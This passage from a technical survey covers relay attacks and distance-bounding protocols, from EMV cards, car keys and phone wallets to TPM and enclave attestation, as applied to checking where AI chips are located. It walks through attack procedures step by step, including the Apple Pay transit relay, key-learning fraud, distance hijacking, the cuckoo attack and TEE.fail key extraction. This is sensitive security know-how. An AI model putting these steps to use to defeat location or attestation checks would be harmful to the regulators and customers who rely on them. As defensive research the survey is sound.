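| Makes the terminal send its fresh number at the start of a 30-byte command | 27 ms | 4,000 km |

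The clock tricks work because the card has no precise clock of its own and takes its clock signal from the reader, which in this attack belongs to the attacker.

Natural variation in a card's computing time has the same effect. Suppose honest cards take between 99 and 100 ms to reply, so the terminal has to accept replies that take up to 100 ms. If the victim's card replies in 99 ms, an attacker has 1 ms to relay the messages, which is enough to cover 150 km each way by radio or 100 km by optical fibre.

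Drimer and Murdoch therefore built a defence that keeps the calculation out of the timed phase. They ran the Hancke–Kuhn protocol over the wires between card and terminal, with 64 rounds and no errors allowed. They estimated that an attacker who used every known trick and sent signals at the speed of light would have to be within about 6 m. The defence adds little to the card, mainly two registers and some control logic.

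Contactless cards face a tighter time limit. In *Challenges in Distance-Bounding*, Boureanu and Vaudenay consider a supermarket till that must accept a card held 1 cm away but reject the card of a shopper standing 1 m away. The round-trip travel times differ by 6.6 ns, so the card has only that long to receive the challenge, compute the answer and send it.

A precise measurement settles a dispute only if both sides trust the terminal that made it. Under British practice in 2007, customers were liable for fraud that involved their PINs, while banks chose the cards and merchants ran the terminals. Drimer and Murdoch thought this unfair because customers could not check whether a terminal was genuine. The times that a landmark reports for an AI chip are likewise only as reliable as the landmark.

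### Car keys

A car with passive keyless entry sends out a weak signal. A key within a few metres detects it and replies by radio, which unlocks the car without the driver pressing a button and allows the engine to start. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011) tested ten models from eight manufacturers. Messina (2011) reported that the team could open all ten and drive them away.

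The team built two relays, one with a cable and one with a radio link, and called both inexpensive. Each picks up the car's signal and reproduces it near the key without decoding it, so it works with any protocol or encryption. The relay needs to carry only the car's signal, because the key's reply reaches the car without help. The attack worked with the key up to 50 m away and out of sight.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of keyless entry for cars, still lists relaying among the old attacks that need viable solutions. Newer cars and phones contain chips that measure distance with ultra-wideband radio, whose pulses are short enough to locate a device to within centimetres. But Leu (2023), in *Secure Ranging*, showed that an attacker without any key could make Apple's U1 chip report too short a distance in about 4% of measurements. If a lock accepted a single short measurement and attempts were independent,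 an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

### Phone wallets and the EMV time limits

Phones made relays easier to build, because a phone with a contactless chip can act as either a card or a reader and already has a long-distance connection. Francis, Hancke and colleagues (2011), in *Practical Relay Attack on Contactless Transactions by Using NFC Mobile Phones*, carried out a relay using only ordinary phones.

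Phone wallets normally require a fingerprint or face scan before paying, which should make them safer than cards, but Apple Pay makes an exception for public transport so that passengers can go through ticket barriers without unlocking their phones. In *Practical EMV Relay Protection*, Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) used this exception to take payments of any amount from a locked iPhone at any EMV reader, if its owner had set up a Visa card for transport. Their page *Our Attacks on ApplePay-Visa & Visa-Level1* includes a video in which they take £1,000.

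This attack forwards messages and also changes a value in two of the iPhone's replies, so that the shop's reader treats the payment as approved by the owner. The researchers told Apple in October 2020 and Visa in May 2021, but the companies did not agree on which of them should fix the flaw. According to *Apple Pay in Transit Mode*, the attack still worked in 2024, although either company could have stopped it alone.

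By then both Visa and Mastercard had proposed protection against relays. *Practical EMV Relay Protection* reports that Radu and colleagues bypassed Visa's method with rooted phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions on the software. Mastercard's method is a time limit. The 2016 version of the EMV rules, which Kuhn reproduces, describes it as follows:

1. The terminal sends the card a random 32-bit number and times the reply.
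2. The card replies with a random number of its own and with estimates of its shortest and longest processing time and of the time needed to transmit the reply.
3. The terminal computes a limit from these estimates. If the reply took longer, it tries up to two more times with new numbers, in case an error or another task on the device caused the delay.
4. The card later signs the estimates together with the payment data, so that a relay cannot change them unnoticed.
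5. If every attempt was too slow, the terminal can decline the payment or refer it to the bank, depending on its settings.

*Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, by Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, presents the first implementation and reports that it stopped relays as slow as those researchers had so far demonstrated against EMV. Kuhn's figures suggest why faster relays could pass. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks add at least a few milliseconds of delay, often more than ten, which a time limit can catch. But some cheap radio chips pass each bit straight to the transmitter and add only a few tens of microseconds. A relay that needed 30 µs in each direction and covered 5 km would delay the reply by about 93 µs, which is less than the 100 µs steps in which the EMV rules state their times.

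Kuhn measured a similar gap in the proximity check of MIFARE cards, which many door locks use. The card he tested specified a maximum reply time of 1.7 ms but needed only 1.6 ms. He estimated the total slack at 0.1–0.2 ms, enough for a signal to travel at least 15 km and back. When he timed the same exchange with ordinary software on a PC, it took almost 15 ms, so he recommended that card readers record the times in hardware.

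Radu and colleagues likewise found that Mastercard's limits would be more reliable at the level of ISO 14443, close to the radio hardware, than in the payment software above it. They say on their undated page *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments* that Mastercard and EMVCo, which maintains the EMV rules, have accepted a protocol of this kind and that it is being added to the ISO standard. Fast relays will still have some time to pass messages within the limits. At 106 kilobits per second, the data rate in Hancke's experiment, a single bit lasts 9.4 µs, in which light travels 2.8 km.

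## Cooperating provers and the limits of distance bounding, 2004–2019

Time limits protect an honest cardholder from strangers who relay her messages, but they do less to stop a cardholder who wants to cheat. The Brands–Chaum protocol is vulnerable to terrorist fraud because the prover can share its committed bits with an accomplice and sign the transcript afterwards.

The Hancke–Kuhn protocol has no final signature, so the accomplice needs even less help. Vaudenay explains in *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* that the prover computes the two registers and gives both to the accomplice, who can then answer any challenge. The accomplice cannot work back from the registers to the key, and the next check will use new registers. In *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats*, Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade compared 42 protocols published between 1993 and 2015 and found new attacks of this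 kind on eleven of them.

### Replies that give away the key

The usual defence ties the replies to the long-term key, so that anyone who has all the replies can compute the key. In the simplest version, the card fills register 0 as in the Hancke–Kuhn protocol but computes register 1 as register 0 XOR the key.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
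| Register 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The verifier's challenges reveal only one bit per column, which gives away nothing about the key. But an accomplice with both registers can XOR them to recover the key, 1011. To keep the key secret, the prover must withhold one bit in each column. The accomplice must then guess whenever the verifier asks for the missing bit, so it passes a round with probability 3/4, no better than a stranger who queries the card early.

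Bussard and Bagga proposed a public-key version in 2004. The prover has a private key x and a public key y = gˣ mod p, where p is a large prime.

1. For each check the prover picks two random numbers, u and k, and computes e = ux − k modulo p − 1. It tells the verifier u.
2. It commits separately to every bit of k and every bit of e.
3. In timed round i, the verifier sends a 0 or a 1, and the prover replies with the i-th bit of k or of e accordingly.
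4. With the clock stopped, the prover opens the commitments to the bits that it sent.
5. It proves, without revealing x, that the numbers in all the commitments add up to u times the private key that belongs to y.

For example, if p = 23, x = 7 and u = 3, then k and e must add up to 21. If k is 13 (01101 in binary), then e is 8 (01000). An accomplice that can answer every challenge knows both numbers, so it can add them and divide by 3 to get the private key, x. Bussard and Bagga put the chance of passing m rounds without knowing both numbers at 2⁻ᵐ.

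In 2012 Aslı Bay and colleagues showed that the scheme prevents neither terrorist fraud nor distance fraud. One gap is in step 4, where the verifier opens only one commitment from each pair and so never checks that the other contains a bit.

Suppose the prover chooses its bits at random, with 1011 as the first four bits of k and 00110 as e. These add up to 22 + 6 = 28, but the total has to be 21 modulo 22. The prover therefore commits to the number 15 in place of the last bit of k, because 28 + 15 = 43 leaves a remainder of 21. It gives the accomplice the random bits, which are unrelated to x. The fraud succeeds if the verifier asks for the last bit of e, because nobody then opens the commitment to 15. This happens with probability 1/2, although five rounds should have reduced the chance of fraud to 1/32. A prover that makes the first four bits of k and e identical can also commit distance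 fraud half the time, by sending its replies before the challenges arrive.

The XOR version has a different weakness, which exposes honest owners to strangers. *Subtle kinks in distance-bounding* (2013) calls the attack key-learning mafia fraud:

1. The attacker sits between an honest card and a genuine reader and forwards everything, except that he flips one challenge, for example the third.
2. The card replies from the wrong register, and the attacker passes the bit on.
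3. If the reader accepts the card, both registers hold the same bit in that place, so the third bit of the key is 0. If the reader rejects it, the bit is 1.

Each check reveals one bit, so 128 checks reveal a 128-bit key, after which the attacker no longer needs the card. The Swiss-Knife protocol of 2008 prevents this by having the card authenticate the whole transcript before the reader announces its decision. The final signature in the Brands–Chaum protocol authenticates the transcript in much the same way.

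Terrorist fraud becomes possible again if the verifier tolerates some wrong replies to allow for transmission errors. Vaudenay credits Hancke with noticing that the prover can then give an accomplice slightly wrong registers. Suppose a check has 100 rounds and allows ten errors. The prover flips one of the two stored bits in twenty of the rounds. Each of these replies is wrong only if the challenge selects the flipped bit, so the accomplice makes about ten errors and passes 59% of the time. The key the accomplice computes from the registers is wrong in twenty unknown places, which leaves about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities to try.

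### Competing definitions of terrorist fraud

These attacks left it unclear how much help a prover could give before it had, in effect, given away its key. Cryptographers proposed several formal definitions. In each, the prover helps an accomplice pass, and the test is what someone could later do with everything the accomplice saw.

| Definition | A protocol resists terrorist fraud if, after any successful fraud, … |
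|---|---|
| Simulation-based (2011) | somebody with the accomplice's record can pass alone at least as often as the accomplice did with help |
| Game-based (2013) | somebody with the record can do better than the best ordinary mafia fraud |
| Collusion fraud (2013) | an attacker who learned from the fraud can pass later with at least a stated probability |
| Post-collusion security (2019) | false proofs of proximity become possible in later checks without any further help |

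In a protocol that is secure against terrorist fraud, a prover that helps an accomplice also enables the accomplice to impersonate it later. This risk is meant to deter the prover from helping.

Marc Fischlin and Cristina Onete worked on the first two definitions and designed a protocol with a deliberate back door to satisfy the strict, simulation-based one. A device can pass without the main key if it presents a good approximation of a second key, though each wrong bit lowers its chance. An accomplice who has received noisy registers can therefore reuse them later, but a stranger can also guess an approximate key. Vaudenay calculated that, with 144 rounds of which 90% must be correct, the back door raises a stranger's chance from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000. Getting back to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes 724 rounds. He thought it unreasonable to weaken the protection against strangers, which most users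 want from distance bounding, to protect against a rarer fraud.

The game-based definition has the opposite problem. Fischlin and Onete had proved that a modified Swiss-Knife protocol satisfied it. The prover in this protocol has two keys. It uses the first to compute register 0 and authenticate the transcript, and the second to derive register 1. Vaudenay pointed out that a prover could give an accomplice register 0 and the second key, then use the first key to authenticate the transcript. The accomplice would pass every time, but the second key would not help it in later checks. He concluded that either the proof was wrong or the definition failed to capture terrorist fraud.

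Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay preferred the collusion-fraud definition and built a family of protocols called SKI. *Practical & Provably Secure Distance-Bounding* (2015) proves these protocols secure even over noisy channels. The verifier has three possible challenges. Two of them select a register, and the reply to the third combines both registers with one bit of information about the key. Anyone who can answer all three challenges can compute that bit, so an owner who helps often enough gives away the whole key. With a 10% error allowance, limiting an attacker's chance of success to one in a million takes 76 rounds against a stranger, 163 against distance fraud and 531 against collusion fraud.

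### Why every definition excludes a shared key

None of these definitions counts it as a break when the prover gives its accomplice the key, because if they did, no protocol would be secure. A device's replies depend on its program, its key, its random choices and the messages it receives. A second device with the same program and key, in the same place, can send equally good replies equally fast, so a verifier that accepts the genuine prover there must also accept the copy.

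Kılınç and Vaudenay, in *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware*, call this the trivial attack. They observe that earlier work artificially excluded it by assuming that a malicious prover would never share its key. The assumption has some basis for a cardholder, since a friend who borrows her key once might keep using it. The owner of a diverted AI chip doesn't have this worry because the accomplice near the landmark is his own machine, and he has good reason to copy the key there if he can read it.

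Boureanu, Gerault and Lafourcade (2018), in *Implementation-Level Corruptions in Distance Bounding*, argue that resistance to terrorist fraud is irrelevant. They distinguish a black-box prover, whose user can only operate the device from outside, from a white-box prover, whose user can see inside it. The distinction suits AI chips well. A chip owner with only black-box access has no internal secrets to share. If the owner has white-box access, they can share the key itself. The older definitions of terrorist-fraud resistance matter mainly in the intermediate case, where the owner can read the timed replies but not the key.

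### Distance hijacking

A dishonest prover can also do without an accomplice if an honest device happens to be near the verifier. In 2012 Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, described how this works against Brands–Chaum:

1. An honest prover near the verifier sends its commitment and answers all the timed challenges.
2. It opens the commitment and signs the transcript. The attacker jams this last message so that the verifier does not receive it, but reads it himself.
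3. The attacker signs the same transcript with his own key and sends it to the verifier with the opened commitment.

The commitment, timing and signature all pass the verifier's checks. The verifier concludes that the attacker is nearby because nothing in the timed phase showed who sent the bits. For example, if a company lets staff log in to a mainframe only from inside the building, a thief with a stolen smartcard could log in from a van in the car park by exploiting an employee who is logging in at her desk.

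Cremers and colleagues found such attacks on 10 of 19 published protocols, and only two of the attacks were already known. Protocols that closely followed Brands–Chaum were vulnerable. Those derived from Hancke–Kuhn resisted the attacks because their timed replies depend on a key that the honest neighbour doesn't share with the attacker. These protocols can still fail if nearby honest devices run a different protocol with a compatible timed phase.

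Two simple repairs do not work. If each prover XORs its name into its replies, an attacker whose name differs from a nearby honest prover's in k bits can guess those bits and overpower them with a stronger signal, succeeding with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Encrypting the untimed messages does not help because the attacker can pose as a verifier to the honest prover, which then sends the attacker its commitment and signature over a secure channel.

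Putting the prover's identity into the commitment along with the secret bits stops the attack. The attacker cannot then commit to the same bits under his own name, because he does not learn them until the timed phase ends. Alternatively, the prover can hash its name together with a secret random number and XOR the result into its replies. Neither change needs an extra message.

A data centre with thousands of chips has many honest neighbours whose replies a diverted chip could try to pass off as its own. But if each chip has to sign the landmark's number while the clock runs, the timed reply identifies the key that signed it, so a neighbour's signature is of no use to the diverted chip. A design that moved the signature out of the timed phase for better precision would need the repair.

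### Hardware that its owner cannot read

In 2018, Kılınç and Vaudenay proposed keeping keys out of their owners' hands instead of assuming that owners would protect them. Their secure-hardware model has a verifier, a prover and a piece of hardware. The hardware holds the key, runs only its specified program and communicates only with the prover. The prover is everything else under the owner's control, and it may behave dishonestly in any way. For an AI accelerator, the hardware is the part of the chip that holds the signing key, and the prover is the host computer with its software and network connection.

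The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a key while no hardware with that key is nearby. The established frauds differ only in who else takes part. Terrorist fraud does not restrict this, so mafia fraud, distance fraud and distance hijacking are special cases of it.

The main theorem is that a protocol in this model is secure against terrorist fraud if and only if the hardware's program, used on its own as an honest prover, is secure against mafia fraud in the ordinary model. A dishonest owner has no secret that a stranger lacks, so a stranger with access to the hardware's messages could do everything the owner does. Any successful terrorist fraud is therefore also a successful mafia fraud against the hardware. Conversely, a dishonest owner can carry out any attack that a stranger can.

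If the owner's equipment only forwards messages, terrorist fraud and mafia fraud become equivalent. A protocol that prevents mafia fraud then also prevents distance fraud and distance hijacking, but one that prevents those two can still be vulnerable to a relay attack.

One of their protocols shows how much this simplifies the design. The verifier and the hardware compute two secret strings in advance, one containing all the challenges and the other all the replies. In each timed round, the hardware sends the next reply if the challenge is the expected one, and otherwise stops for good. The protocol depends on honest hardware that waits for each challenge, because a dishonest prover would know every reply in advance and could send them early. A stranger's chance of passing n rounds is at most about 3/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 1 in 699,000 for twenty rounds, compared with 1 in 315 for twenty Hancke–Kuhn rounds.

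Hiding the key is necessary for this result but not sufficient. If a Brands–Chaum device keeps its signing key in secure hardware but lets ordinary software on the host choose the committed bits, the owner can send the bits to an accomplice and have the hardware sign the transcript afterwards, as in the old fraud. Kılınç and Vaudenay show that computation outside the hardware cannot add to the protocol's security because an attacker can skip it, so the hardware must perform every step that security depends on.

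A check can meet this condition if the chip receives the landmark's number, signs it and returns the signature, because the host only has to pass messages. The owner is then no better off than the gang in the restaurant. He can relay messages, and the measured time is the only safeguard against this.

This all assumes that the hardware never leaks the key. Kılınç and Vaudenay concede that a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as power consumption, may break a tamper-resistant chip. They still consider expensive hardware a better foundation than an attacker's reluctance to share the key, and add that protection against mafia fraud would survive a break. That protection helps an honest cardholder, because a stranger still does not have the key, but it does not help a landmark when the chip's owner broke it.

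### Several verifiers against several colluders

Adding landmarks does not solve the problem of a copied key, because their overlapping circles locate a device only if the same device answered all of them. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that verifiers cannot establish a position this way against colluders at several places, even if the verifiers coordinate their messages in secret.

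In an example with two verifiers, A and B are 1,200 km apart, and the prover claims to be halfway between them. Signals travel at the vacuum speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and computing takes no time. To prevent two devices from answering separately, the verifiers demand a reply that depends on both challenges. An honest prover receives both challenges after 2 ms, and its replies reach A and B after 4 ms.

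In this case, one colluder is 300 km from A and another is 300 km from B, both on the line between A and B, with nobody in the middle.

| Time | Near A | Near B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A sends its challenge | B sends its challenge |
| 1 ms | The colluder keeps A's challenge and forwards a copy to its partner | The colluder keeps B's challenge and forwards a copy to its partner |
| 3 ms | B's challenge arrives, and the colluder computes the reply and sends it to A | A's challenge arrives, and the colluder computes the reply and sends it to B |
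| 4 ms | A receives the correct reply on time | B receives the correct reply on time |

The same argument applies to any number of verifiers in three dimensions. One colluder stands on the straight line from each verifier to the claimed position, at distance r from that position. A message travelling at speed v that would reach the claimed position at time T passes the colluder on its path at T − r/v. No two colluders are more than 2r apart, so a copy reaches every other colluder by T + r/v. An honest prover's reply, sent at T, would pass each colluder at T + r/v. Every colluder therefore has all the messages in time to work out the honest prover's reply. If the prover would use random numbers, the colluders agree on them beforehand.

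More rounds and harder puzzles do not help, because each colluder runs the honest prover's program. According to Chandran and colleagues, the result holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the colluders do not.

The theorem, however, assumes that the colluders have a fast connection that the verifiers do not notice and, between them, one device for each verifier. Its most important assumption is that the claimed position is the prover's only credential, so each colluder can hold everything an honest prover would. Chandran and colleagues say that tamper-proof hardware would get around the problem if it contained a secret, could not be cloned and was issued to every prover in advance.

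The theorem therefore applies to an AI chip only if the signing key can exist outside that chip, so that the owner can load it onto decoys near several landmarks. Adding landmarks then forces the owner to install more decoys, at some cost, but no way of combining the landmarks' measurements can expose the deception. If the owner can put a decoy at the approved address, one is enough.

Colluders still have to stay within a limited region around the verifiers, as *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A colluder must receive a challenge from one verifier and get a reply to the other in time. If A and B allow 5 ms instead of 4 ms, a colluder's distances from them can add up to at most 1,500 km, so it can be up to 450 km to the side of the midpoint between them. A passed check therefore shows that somebody with the key has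 equipment in the region, but not that the chip is there.

### Bounded retrieval and quantum signals

Chandran and colleagues found one exception. Secure positioning is possible against any number of colluders if there is a limit on how much data they can keep, an assumption known as the bounded-retrieval model. One verifier broadcasts a very large stream of random data, and another sends a short key that determines which parts of the stream to use. The two signals meet only at the claimed position. A device there can pick out the right parts as they go by, while a colluder elsewhere would have to store or forward the whole stream.

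The limit is hard to enforce. *Quantum position verification* objects that a mirror might forward the stream without storing anything. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) adds that the original proofs had to assume that an adversary cannot compute joint functions of its inputs. The limit is especially hard to enforce for a landmark on the internet, because the data centre's owner can copy whatever the landmark sends down a cable and forward it at the same rate.

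Quantum signals are meant to block a different step of the colluders' strategy, in which each colluder keeps what it receives and also forwards it. *The Garden-Hose Model* (2011) explains that this is impossible with an unknown quantum state, which cannot be copied. But Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) that colluders can still cheat if they share enough entanglement, a kind of correlation between distant particles. The best general attack in *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) needs a number of entangled pairs that grows exponentially with message length, so quantum protocols may be secure in practice.

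Kavuri and colleagues have demonstrated a quantum protocol for verifying location, with verifiers 195 m apart. It confined the prover to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than any classical protocol could with the same delays, but the guarantee holds only against colluders who share very little entanglement beforehand. The prover also has to measure entangled particles, which an AI accelerator has no equipment to do.

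## Relayed hardware attestations, 2008–2026

Kılınç and Vaudenay's model needs hardware that holds a key its owner cannot read. By 2008 many ordinary computers contained an inexpensive approximation of it, a security chip called the trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM has its own signing key and a set of registers in which the computer records hashes of the software it loads. When a verifier sends a fresh number, the TPM signs it together with the registers, producing an attestation of both the device and its software.

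A TPM's manufacturer supplies a certificate for its key. In 2008, Parno pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that this certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, not that the TPM is in the computer the user is sitting at.

### The cuckoo attack

Suppose Alice wants to know whether her PC is free of malware. She plugs in a small device she trusts, which asks the PC's TPM for an attestation.

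1. Malware on the PC intercepts the fresh number and forwards it to a computer that the attacker owns.
2. The attacker's computer runs exactly the software that Alice hopes to find, and its TPM signs the number and the registers.
3. The malware passes the signature and the certificate to Alice's device.
4. Every check succeeds, so Alice trusts her PC and types her password into the malware.

Parno called this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. He also wrote out the user's assumptions in formal logic and showed that they imply a contradiction, that the user's PC is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The faulty assumption is that the TPM the computer presents is the one inside it.

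One of Parno's remedies was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. This would help Alice, who knows where her computer is but not which key it contains. A landmark already has the AI chip's public key on file and has to determine where the chip is, so a printed hash wouldn't help. Parno thought a special port wired directly to the TPM would be more secure, but doubted that manufacturers would agree to add one.

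Parno also considered distance bounding but rejected it. A TPM of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth almost four times, and the signing time varied considerably.

Even cutting the PC's network connection would not be enough. Manufacturers had designed TPMs to resist software attacks, not physical ones, so an attacker who owned a TPM could extract its key and copy it into the malware. The malware could then imitate the TPM without contacting anyone, much like a decoy near a landmark.

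In 2020, *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* repeated the 2008 objection to timing. It found that newer hardware signed faster, but that signing times still varied too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. It added that distance identifies a device only if no other device is in range. Neither objection is decisive for AI chips, because a landmark can tell chips apart by their keys and needs to measure distance only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

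### ProximiTEE measures the length of a cable

Intel's SGX lets a processor run a program inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system cannot read. A customer can request an attestation of the enclave before sending it confidential data. An attacker who controls the operating system can relay this request to his own machine, where another genuine enclave answers it and receives the data. He can then take as long as he likes to measure that machine's power consumption, or wait until somebody discovers a new flaw in SGX.

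Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018), in *ProximiTEE*, proposed plugging a small trusted device into the server. The customer knows the device's public key in advance. A later doctoral thesis by Puddu describes the check in detail:

1. The customer opens an encrypted connection to the device.
2. The device obtains a normal attestation from the enclave, learns the enclave's public key and uses it to set up a second encrypted connection.
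3. The timed phase begins. The device sends a random number r over this connection, and the enclave replies with r + 1. They do this 50 times.
4. If at least 15 correct replies arrive within 186 µs each, the device tells the customer that the enclave is on this server. All further messages to the enclave pass through the device.

As in the Hancke–Kuhn protocol, the slow cryptography is done before timing starts. Computing a reply took 6–10 µs on the processors tested, and at most 20 µs under full load. A TPM cannot do this because it offers only a fixed set of slow operations, while an enclave can run any program.

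The team built a prototype from a USB 3.0 development board and simulated a relay to a second computer at the other end of a one-metre Ethernet cable. They gave the attacker several advantages. His computer had the answers ready, so it needed no time to compute them, and the team halved the measured network delays to allow for faster network hardware. Over 20 million rounds, honest and relayed, they obtained these results:

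| | Enclave on the same server | Relay over one metre of Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply time | 185 µs | 264 µs |
| Range containing 95% of replies | 150–200 µs | 209–650 µs |
| Probability of passing the check | 0.999999977 | 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The last row must be a calculation, because nobody could observe a probability of 10⁻³⁴ in 20 million rounds. If the rounds are independent, it corresponds to an honest reply meeting the limit about two times in three and a relayed one about once in 1,100. A network that was unusually fast for a few milliseconds could produce several quick replies in a row, so the attacker's real chances may be higher than the table shows, though probably still very small.

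The device keeps sending challenges after the first check. The connection ends if two of the most recent replies take 205 µs or more, so unplugging the device from the server also cuts off the enclave.

### Why this works over a cable but not over the internet

The relay added 79 µs on average. Light can travel through about 8 km of fibre and back in that time, but the two computers were only a metre apart, so nearly all of the delay came from the network hardware and software. The device could detect the delay because honest replies over USB varied by only 10–20 µs.

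Puddu concludes that both this variation and the time to compute a reply should be smaller than the delay a relay adds. The prototype does not always meet this condition, even inside a data centre. InfiniBand, a fast network common in large computing clusters, can connect neighbouring servers with a delay of 7 µs, which the prototype could not reliably detect. A faster device connected directly to the server's circuit board might detect it.

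The condition fails by a wide margin over the internet. Even well-optimised links between data centres in the same region take a millisecond or more. A landmark that allows one millisecond of slack gives an attacker more than twelve times the delay that exposed the relay in the experiment. Such a check may still distinguish between countries but cannot distinguish between neighbouring servers.

Measuring the cable also doesn't show where the device is. Puddu assumes that the attacker controls the server's software but cannot touch the server, which suits a cloud customer worried about hackers. But the owner of a diverted AI chip could ship the server abroad with the device still plugged in, and the device would still measure a short cable. Someone would have to guard the device, or a landmark would have to time its responses too. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* raises a similar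 objection to attached devices in general, that they must remain intact in an untrusted environment.

### The claim about leaked keys

The abstract of the first version of *ProximiTEE* described attestation as secure "regardless of a compromised OS or leaked attestation keys". Timing alone does not achieve this because, as Puddu says, an attacker with a leaked key could imitate an enclave on the very server the customer wants to use and pass any proximity test.

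The promise depends on a procedure that Dhar and colleagues presented as a second solution in their 2019 revision. The owner restarts the server from the attached device, which loads a minimal operating system without network functions. This system starts a genuine enclave, and the device gives the enclave a secret. The enclave encrypts the secret so that only the same enclave on the same processor can recover it. From then on, this enclave checks other enclaves on the server directly. The device no longer relies on Intel's attestation keys, so a key leaked from another processor is useless to the attacker.

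This requires trustworthy start-up firmware and an honest owner, who has to press a button on the device to confirm that the restart is real. The procedure protects the owner from outsiders with leaked keys. But the owner of a diverted chip could press the button while the device was connected to an imitation, so the procedure can't protect a landmark from the owner.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU attestation

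Cloud companies have since moved from enclaves to confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and many can share one server. When a virtual machine is confidential, the processor encrypts its memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has extended the protection to GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection works only together with the CPU's.

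In 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker could break the CPU's part with less than $1,000 of equipment, mostly second-hand. They used it to observe the traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. It works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce recognisable patterns.

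Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false attestations for programs that had no protection. They also recovered signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

The team then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran AI software on an unprotected GPU while users' checks reported that Nvidia's protection was active. The GPU attestation was genuine, and the team did not extract the GPU's on-die key. But users had to rely on the CPU's attestation, which the team could forge, to know that the attested GPU belonged to their virtual machine.

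A borrowed attestation would not by itself let a diverted chip pass a location check, because the landmark checks for a signature from that chip's own key. But a verifier that accepted any genuine Nvidia GPU might credit a GPU to the wrong site or count the same one twice.

Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD takes the same position. This may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it does not much help a regulator who suspects the operator. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. They report that some services have reacted by checking where the hardware is, or by accepting only particular CPUs known to be in secure places.

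### Proof of Cloud

The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a valid attestation is no longer enough to establish physical security, so somebody has to confirm separately who controls the hardware and that it is safe from tampering. But putting that confirmation in a second document creates a new opportunity for relays. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains a genuine attestation from his own machine and presents it with a certificate that a reputable organisation has published for a different machine. Both documents are valid, and a verifier who checks them separately won't notice the mismatch.

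Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a way to tie the two together. The cloud provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers, and the verifier checks that the virtual machine is running on the server with that TPM. The stronger version of the design, for a customer who rents a whole server, works as follows:

1. When the server starts, its TPM records hashes of the main software, including a simulated TPM that serves the virtual machine.
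2. The simulated TPM creates a signing key that works only while these hashes match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a hash of the corresponding public key.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its CPU attestation.
4. The verifier sends a fresh number, which both the CPU attestation and the TPM's attestation must include. It then checks that the key hashes match, that both attestations describe the same software, and that the provider's certificate covers the physical TPM.

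The software hashes alone could not identify a server, since servers with identical software produce identical hashes. The certificate identifies the server, and the other checks are meant to ensure that the virtual machine is running on that server.

Rezabek and colleagues list six attacks by someone who controls all of the server's software:

- running the virtual machine on one computer and fetching TPM attestations from another
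- forging the TPM's attestation or the recorded hashes
- hiding a mismatch between the records of the CPU and the TPM
- intercepting messages between the virtual machine and the TPM
- substituting another TPM's certificate or signing key
- running a modified version of the simulated TPM

They treat the relay as the main threat and the other five attacks as ways of carrying it out or concealing it. They prove that the design resists all six under their assumptions, and estimate that a check takes about 0.6 seconds. A door lock that relied on timing would need a far faster check, but this design does not use timing. The verifier instead learns the location from a certificate in which the provider promises that the TPM is in one of its data centres.

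The assumptions exclude physical tampering, compromised supply chains and hardware flaws unknown when the system was installed. They also require someone to erase sensitive keys when a server leaves the data centre. The argument for trusting the provider is that it would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own customers than it could gain. That is plausible for Google, whose cloud hosted the tests, but much less so for a small reseller who bought AI chips to divert them.

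An attacker with an extracted CPU key could also break the link between the two attestations. The attacker could rent a certified server, copy the hash of its simulated TPM's key into a forged CPU attestation, and run the program elsewhere. To prevent this, the verifier would need to know which CPU belongs with which TPM, and that CPU's key would have to remain secret.

### Relays of attested TLS

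TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation, so the client also learns what hardware and software it is connected to. Many designs send the attestation during the handshake.

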